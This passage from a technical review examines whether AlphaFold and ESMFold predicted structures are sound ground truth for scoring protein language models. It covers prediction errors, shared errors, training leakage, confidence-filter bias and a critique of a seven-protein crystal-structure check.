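Masking residues with a pLDDT below 70 would remove 42% of the human proteome. Setlur and colleagues report a median pLDDT of 91.35 for their Swiss-Prot structures but describe no mask for individual residues. Even with a median that high, many residues could still be unreliable.

### Accuracy against experiment

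Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures from December 2021 to May 2022, after its training data ended. For 102 of these structures, they used electron density maps made without the deposited structures, so the maps couldn't favour those structures over the predictions. The average correlation with the map was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures.

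They also measured how far each Cα atom was from its position in the deposited structure. For comparison, they took pairs of crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| Residues | Median error (ångström) | Error above 2 ångström |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of one protein | 0.3 | 5% |

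Even the most confident predictions differ from experiment about twice as much as two experiments differ from each other. But these errors are measured by superimposing whole chains. If one domain is at the wrong angle, all its residues count as misplaced, although their secondary structure and most of their contacts may be correct. The table therefore probably overstates the error in local labels.

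For whole chains, the median deviation was 1.0 ångström. The sample was easier than most, because 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in the human proteome. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median of 1.46 ångström on a larger set of 3,144 recent chains without a close relative in the training data. That figure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain.

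Terwilliger and colleagues ran AlphaFold themselves, without templates (known structures of related proteins that AlphaFold can use as extra input). They found 81 matching entries in AlphaFold DB, which does use templates. The median deviation from experiment was 1.15 ångström for both sets of predictions, so their results should also apply to the database.

### How the errors reach each label

Terwilliger and colleagues did not compute contacts, DSSP classes, accessibility or pockets, but their measurements give a rough idea of the errors to expect.

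**Contacts** are probably the safest pair labels. Where pLDDT was above 70, predicted distances of 4 to 8 ångström typically differed from experiment by only 0.1 ångström. At the usual cutoff of 8 ångström, an error of that size could change the label only for pairs between 7.9 and 8.1 ångström apart. In an evenly packed protein, about 4% of contacts lie between 7.9 and 8.0 ångström. The error is probably larger for long-range contacts, because the 0.1 ångström figure includes many pairs that are close along the chain, where the backbone nearly fixes their distance.

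**DSSP classes** should also be reliable inside helices and strands, because DSSP still counts a hydrogen bond when the atoms are much further apart than normal (see the section on secondary structure). But about 10% of residues had predicted backbone angles more than 30° from those in the deposited structure. Many of these are probably in loops and at the ends of segments, where DSSP labels are least stable anyway. In regions with very low pLDDT, AlphaFold tends to produce a loose ribbon, which DSSP labels as coil. Without a mask, disordered residues would get the same label as ordinary loops.

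**Accessibility** depends on side chains, and 20% of predicted side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70 were in a clearly different position in the deposited structure. Between pairs of crystal forms, 6% of side chains differed. A rotated side chain can expose or cover its neighbours, which matters most for residues near the cutoff between buried and exposed.

A missing partner can cause larger errors. AlphaFold correctly predicted the shape of one chain from a trimer whose three copies wrap around each other, although it received only a single copy. That shape makes sense only in the trimer. Measuring accessibility on the predicted chain alone would mislabel residues covered by the other copies as exposed.

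**Pockets** are the most sensitive to prediction errors, because the shape of a cavity depends on many side chains. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 7% of predicted side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data, and they think the true share of errors lies between 7% and 20%. Residues that the original papers named, often for their function, were no better, with 53 of 733 contradicting the data. If errors were independent, a pocket lined by 12 residues would have a 58% to 93% chance of at least one wrong side chain. A list of the residues near the site is less sensitive to these errors than the predicted cavity, but AlphaFold DB models contain no ligand from which to measure distances.

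### Errors that both networks share

A correct label is correct whichever method produced it, so circularity matters only where AlphaFold is wrong. Suppose a head has a true precision of p. Let s be the share of its correct pairs that AlphaFold also places in contact, and f the share of its incorrect pairs that AlphaFold wrongly places in contact. Its precision against AlphaFold's labels is

p · s + (1 − p) · f

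Suppose 60% of the contacts a head predicts are real (p = 0.60), and AlphaFold's structures contain 97% of those (s = 0.97). If AlphaFold's errors are unrelated to the head's, its structures might contain only 1% of the head's false contacts (f = 0.01), and the measured precision is 0.59, slightly below the true value. If they contain a quarter of the false contacts, the measured precision rises to 0.68, because those contacts are counted as correct.

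AlphaFold and ESM-2 probably share some errors. AlphaFold was trained partly to predict hidden residues in its input alignment. Jumper and colleagues included this task so that the network would learn from residues that vary together. ESM-2 was trained on a similar task with single sequences, so both networks can learn a coupling between residues that don't touch within the chain.

PDB entry 7e1d, one of Terwilliger and colleagues' structures, shows how this could happen. In the crystal, two identical chains swap a domain, so each chain's domain packs against the other copy. AlphaFold predicted one compact chain. If a language model ranked those between-copy contacts highly, they would count as correct against AlphaFold's structure but not against a single chain from the crystal. ESM-1b made this kind of error, predicting contacts between copies, on the two-copy complex that Rao and colleagues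 described.

It is unclear how much using predicted structures as ground truth affects published scores. It can't matter much for single-domain proteins with confident predictions, because AlphaFold makes few errors on them. It could matter more for proteins that form complexes, contain repeats or have several stable shapes.

### ESMFold labels for ESM-2

ESMFold needs no alignment because it gets its evolutionary information from ESM-2's vectors. In Parsan and colleagues' test, its predictions were far less accurate without those vectors. If ESM-2 misses a contact, ESMFold will probably miss it too, and the miss won't lower ESM-2's score when ESMFold's structure is the ground truth.

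High agreement between ESM-2 and ESMFold therefore shows mainly that ESMFold uses information from ESM-2. The problem is worse for latents from ESMFold's trunk, such as Liu and colleagues' disulfide latent, because scoring them against ESMFold labels compares the network with its own output.

ESMFold labels are useful for studying ESMFold, for example to see whether removing a latent changes the predicted structure, but they are a poor test of whether ESM-2 captures a protein's structure correctly. Using a smaller ESM-2 than the one inside ESMFold helps only a little, since both were trained on the same sequences.

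### Models that train on predicted structures

Some protein language models were trained on the AlphaFold predictions they may be scored against. SaProt, whose input pairs each amino acid with a letter for the local shape of the chain, was trained on structures from AlphaFold DB. So was ProstT5, which had the highest secondary-structure scores in Joeres and colleagues' comparison. The training data for ESM3, which models sequence, structure and function together, also included predicted structures.

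Agreement with AlphaFold DB shows that such a model has learned to reproduce AlphaFold's structures, including their errors. Testing it on solved structures is better, but can't show that it found the structure from sequence alone. If a researcher gives SaProt the shape letters from an AlphaFold structure and then scores it against that structure, the input already contains the label, so the researcher should hide the shape letters during the test.

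AlphaFold was trained partly on predicted structures. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They then trained the final network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the confident predictions. To make the task harder, they gave the new network less of each alignment. Training on predictions improved accuracy, but errors that the first network made with high confidence could still have passed to the second.

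### Confidence filters favour large families

A pLDDT filter removes bad labels, but it also changes which proteins are in the test. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100. Language models also tend to do better on proteins with many relatives, as Rao and colleagues found for ESM-1b. The filter therefore tends to keep the proteins on which the language model does best.

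Suppose a set has 500 proteins from large families and 500 from small ones, and a head's precision is 0.60 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.43. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second pass the filter, the average over the remaining 600 proteins rises to 0.51, although the head hasn't changed.

The remedy is to report scores by alignment depth. Bertoni and colleagues note that AlphaFold DB now supplies each alignment's depth. A plain count of sequences can be misleading because a hundred nearly identical sequences add little information. Jumper and colleagues give less weight to sequences that are at least 80% identical, count the weighted sequences at each position, and take the median over the protein.

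A filtered set also contains few chains that get their shape from other proteins, because AlphaFold is much less accurate when a large share of a chain's contacts are with different proteins in a complex.

### What agreement would show

| Scored model | Labels from solved structures | Labels from AlphaFold DB | Labels from ESMFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Its signal matches the measured structure | Its signal matches a structure that is usually right, but may share ESM-2's errors | ESMFold uses the information that ESM-2 supplies |
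| Potts model | Couplings in the alignment match the measured structure | The same, with a high risk of shared errors because AlphaFold also reads an alignment | Couplings in the alignment match those in ESM-2 |
| SaProt, ProstT5, ESM3 | The model matches the measured structure, perhaps after learning it from predictions | The model reproduces the kind of label it trained on | The model agrees with another predictor |
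| ESMFold's trunk | The trunk predicts structure well | Two structure predictors agree | The trunk matches its own output |

### Setlur and colleagues' seven-protein check

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that using AlphaFold's geometry to describe ESM-2's latents may be circular. To test this, they repeated the analysis on seven proteins with crystal structures. They scored predictions of where a latent in layer 4 is active by the area under the precision–recall curve.

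| PDB entry | Difference from AlphaFold (ångström) | Latent | Active residues | Area, AlphaFold | Area, crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2g8s | 0.13 | 1498 | 182 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 4d79 | 0.43 | 6894 | 17 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| 5zug | 0.30 | 7257 | 16 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| 3dmy | 0.44 | 2231 | 50 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| 9hs1 | 1.51 | 2231 | 28 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| 5oc0 | 0.44 | 6603 | 39 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
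| 5h9f | 4.96 | 4441 | 12 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The areas change by at most 0.031, and their average falls only from 0.667 to 0.660. In these seven cases, the latents didn't depend on the slightly more regular geometry that AlphaFold's structures tend to have compared with crystal structures. This is a fair reply to one version of the objection, that latents might have matched that regularity rather than the real shape of the protein.

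The check provides much less evidence about shared errors, because most of the predicted structures are so close to the crystal structures that the two sets of scores have to be similar. For five of the seven proteins, the AlphaFold prediction is within 0.5 ångström of the crystal structure. Two crystal forms of the same protein usually differ by more than that, with a median of 0.6 ångström in Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison.

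The two exceptions are only slightly more informative. The crystal in entry 9hs1 contains a bound signalling molecule, which might account for some of the 1.51 ångström difference. Entry 5h9f differs by 4.96 ångström, yet its area hardly changes. Most of the classifier's measurements describe a window of 21 residues, so most would stay the same if the difference is mainly a shift between distant parts of the chain. The latent also had the lowest score to begin with and only 12 active residues.

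All seven proteins come from *E. coli*, where AlphaFold predicts 73% of residues with very high confidence, about twice the share for human proteins. Setlur and colleagues don't explain how they chose the seven, or whether they refitted the classifiers to the crystal geometry. They also tested their classifiers on metagenomic proteins, which none of the seven resembles, and they warn that predicted structures are less reliable for metagenomic proteins.

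### Had AlphaFold seen the seven structures?

AlphaFold was trained on structures released up to 30 April 2018. Four of the seven structures (2g8s, 3dmy, 4d79 and 5h9f) date from 2016 or earlier, so they could have been in its training data.

The other three came out later. Entry 5oc0, from Lundgren, Sjostrand and colleagues' *Structure of E. coli superoxide oxidase* (2018), became public on 20 June 2018. The Indian Biological Data Centre (IBDC) lists release dates of 21 November 2018 for 5zug (*Structure of the bacterial acetate channel SatP*, 2018) and 12 November 2025 for 9hs1 (*Crystal structure of the Escherichia coli nucleosidase PpnN (partial alarmone form)*, 2025).

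AlphaFold may have had help predicting a structure even if that structure was released after the cutoff. Qiu and Liao's structure of a close relative of the protein in 5zug (*1.8 angstrom crystal structure of Succinate-Acetate Permease from Citrobacter koseri*, 2018) was released on 25 April 2018, five days before the cutoff. The protein in 9hs1 has another solved structure, 6gfl, described in Proteopedia's *Crystal structure of the Escherichia coli nucleosidase PpnN (apo form)*.

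Experimental structures can also influence AlphaFold's predictions as templates. For human proteins, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues let AlphaFold use templates from a copy of the PDB downloaded in February 2021. If the *E. coli* predictions used the same copy, 5oc0 and 5zug could have served as templates.

AlphaFold may therefore have had a close structure to learn from for each of the seven proteins. This matters because AlphaFold is probably more accurate on proteins with such a structure than on the unsolved ones for which researchers most need it.

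### Tests that break the circle

The cleanest labels come from structures solved after the cutoffs of both the language model and AlphaFold, including the cutoff for AlphaFold's templates. Thorstenson's low-overlap targets, for example, date from September 2022 or later, after ESM-2's training data. Thorstenson counts them as only partly clean for ESMC and AMPLIFY, which date from 2024. Dates alone aren't enough, as the transporter released five days before AlphaFold's cutoff shows. The researcher should also remove proteins with close relatives among the older structures.

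These proteins also allow a direct test for shared errors:

1. Label every pair twice, from the solved structure and from AlphaFold's prediction.
2. Collect the pairs that are in contact only in the prediction and those that are in contact only in the solved structure. Leave out pairs near the cutoff, such as those at 7.9 and 8.1 ångström.
3. Compare how often the head ranks each kind among its top L pairs, using pairs with similar sequence separations.

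The head shares many of AlphaFold's errors if, for example, its top pairs include 20% of the contacts found only in the prediction, 5% of those found only in the solved structure, and 2% of other pairs at the same separations. If the first two figures were reversed, AlphaFold's labels would make the head look worse than it is. Contacts between copies of the chain also need a separate label here.

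The language model and AlphaFold both have little evolutionary information about proteins with few known relatives, so a good score against an experimental structure is harder to explain by coevolution. AlphaFold's labels are least reliable for these proteins, so they can't replace experimental structures. A low score is hard to interpret, because the language model may lack the data to predict the structure.

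**Designed proteins.** A protein designed from scratch has no evolutionary history and therefore no coevolution. If a language model's attention still matches the protein's contacts, the model must be using patterns it learned from other proteins. Designers often keep only the sequences that AlphaFold confidently folds into the intended shape, so testing against AlphaFold's prediction would be circular, and only designs with experimentally solved structures are suitable. Many designs are simple helix bundles, so long-range contacts are a better test than secondary structure.

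**Fold-switching proteins** have two stable structures with different secondary structure or different contacts. AlphaFold usually predicts one confidently and misses the other (*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*), so a pLDDT mask does not flag the missing structure. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined over 280,000 predicted structures from several versions of AlphaFold. The success rate was only 35% even for proteins that were probably in the training data, and they attribute some of the successes to memorised structures.

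The review *Fold-switching proteins* reports that AlphaFold and ESMFold can miss the second fold even when the alignment clearly contains its coevolution signal. A language model could in principle pick up this signal, but AlphaFold's labels would count the contacts unique to that fold as errors. Suppose that, of a head's top 100 pairs, 50 are contacts in both folds, 15 only in the fold AlphaFold predicts, 12 only in the other, and 23 in neither. The head's precision is 0.65 against AlphaFold's prediction and 0.77 against the two solved structures together.

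The 12 contacts are informative because agreement with AlphaFold could not have produced them. They make up 34% of the 35 pairs that would be scored as wrong against AlphaFold's prediction. If only 3% of comparable pairs in the protein are contacts in the second fold, the 34% is strong evidence that the head carries information about that fold. Known fold switchers are rare and many are related, so a study should count families rather than proteins.

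### Report solved and predicted labels separately

A single average over PDB and AlphaFold DB proteins hides any effect of the labels. Three scores are more useful, shown here with invented values for one head:

| Proteins | Labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a solved structure | Solved | 0.46 |
| The same proteins | Predicted | 0.48 |
| Without a solved structure | Predicted | 0.39 |

The first two rows differ only in their labels, so changing the label source raised the score by 0.02. The last two use the same kind of label, so the fall of 0.09 comes from the choice of proteins, or from predictions being less accurate where no experimental structure exists. Splitting the last row by pLDDT and alignment depth would help separate these explanations. All three rows should use the same residues where possible, which means masking any residue that the experiment didn't resolve.

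### When predicted labels are good enough

Predicted labels are good enough for secondary structure, and for contacts within a domain, when pLDDT is high and PAE is low. They suit large searches, such as screening 10,240 latents for candidates, because a few wrong labels seldom change which latents rank near the top. They are also the only practical choice for protein families without a solved structure, as long as the researcher confirms the method on families that have one.

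In Setlur and colleagues' check, changing the source of the structure moved the score by up to 0.03. Such a change is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.3 between two latents, but it could explain a gap of 0.02 on a single protein.

Solved structures are needed for labels that depend on exact side-chain positions, partner chains or ligands, and for proteins with several folds. They are also needed when comparing a model that trained on predicted structures with one that didn't, because labels from AlphaFold would bias the comparison towards the first. For most other questions, a few hundred recent solved structures are enough to check a result from a much larger predicted set.
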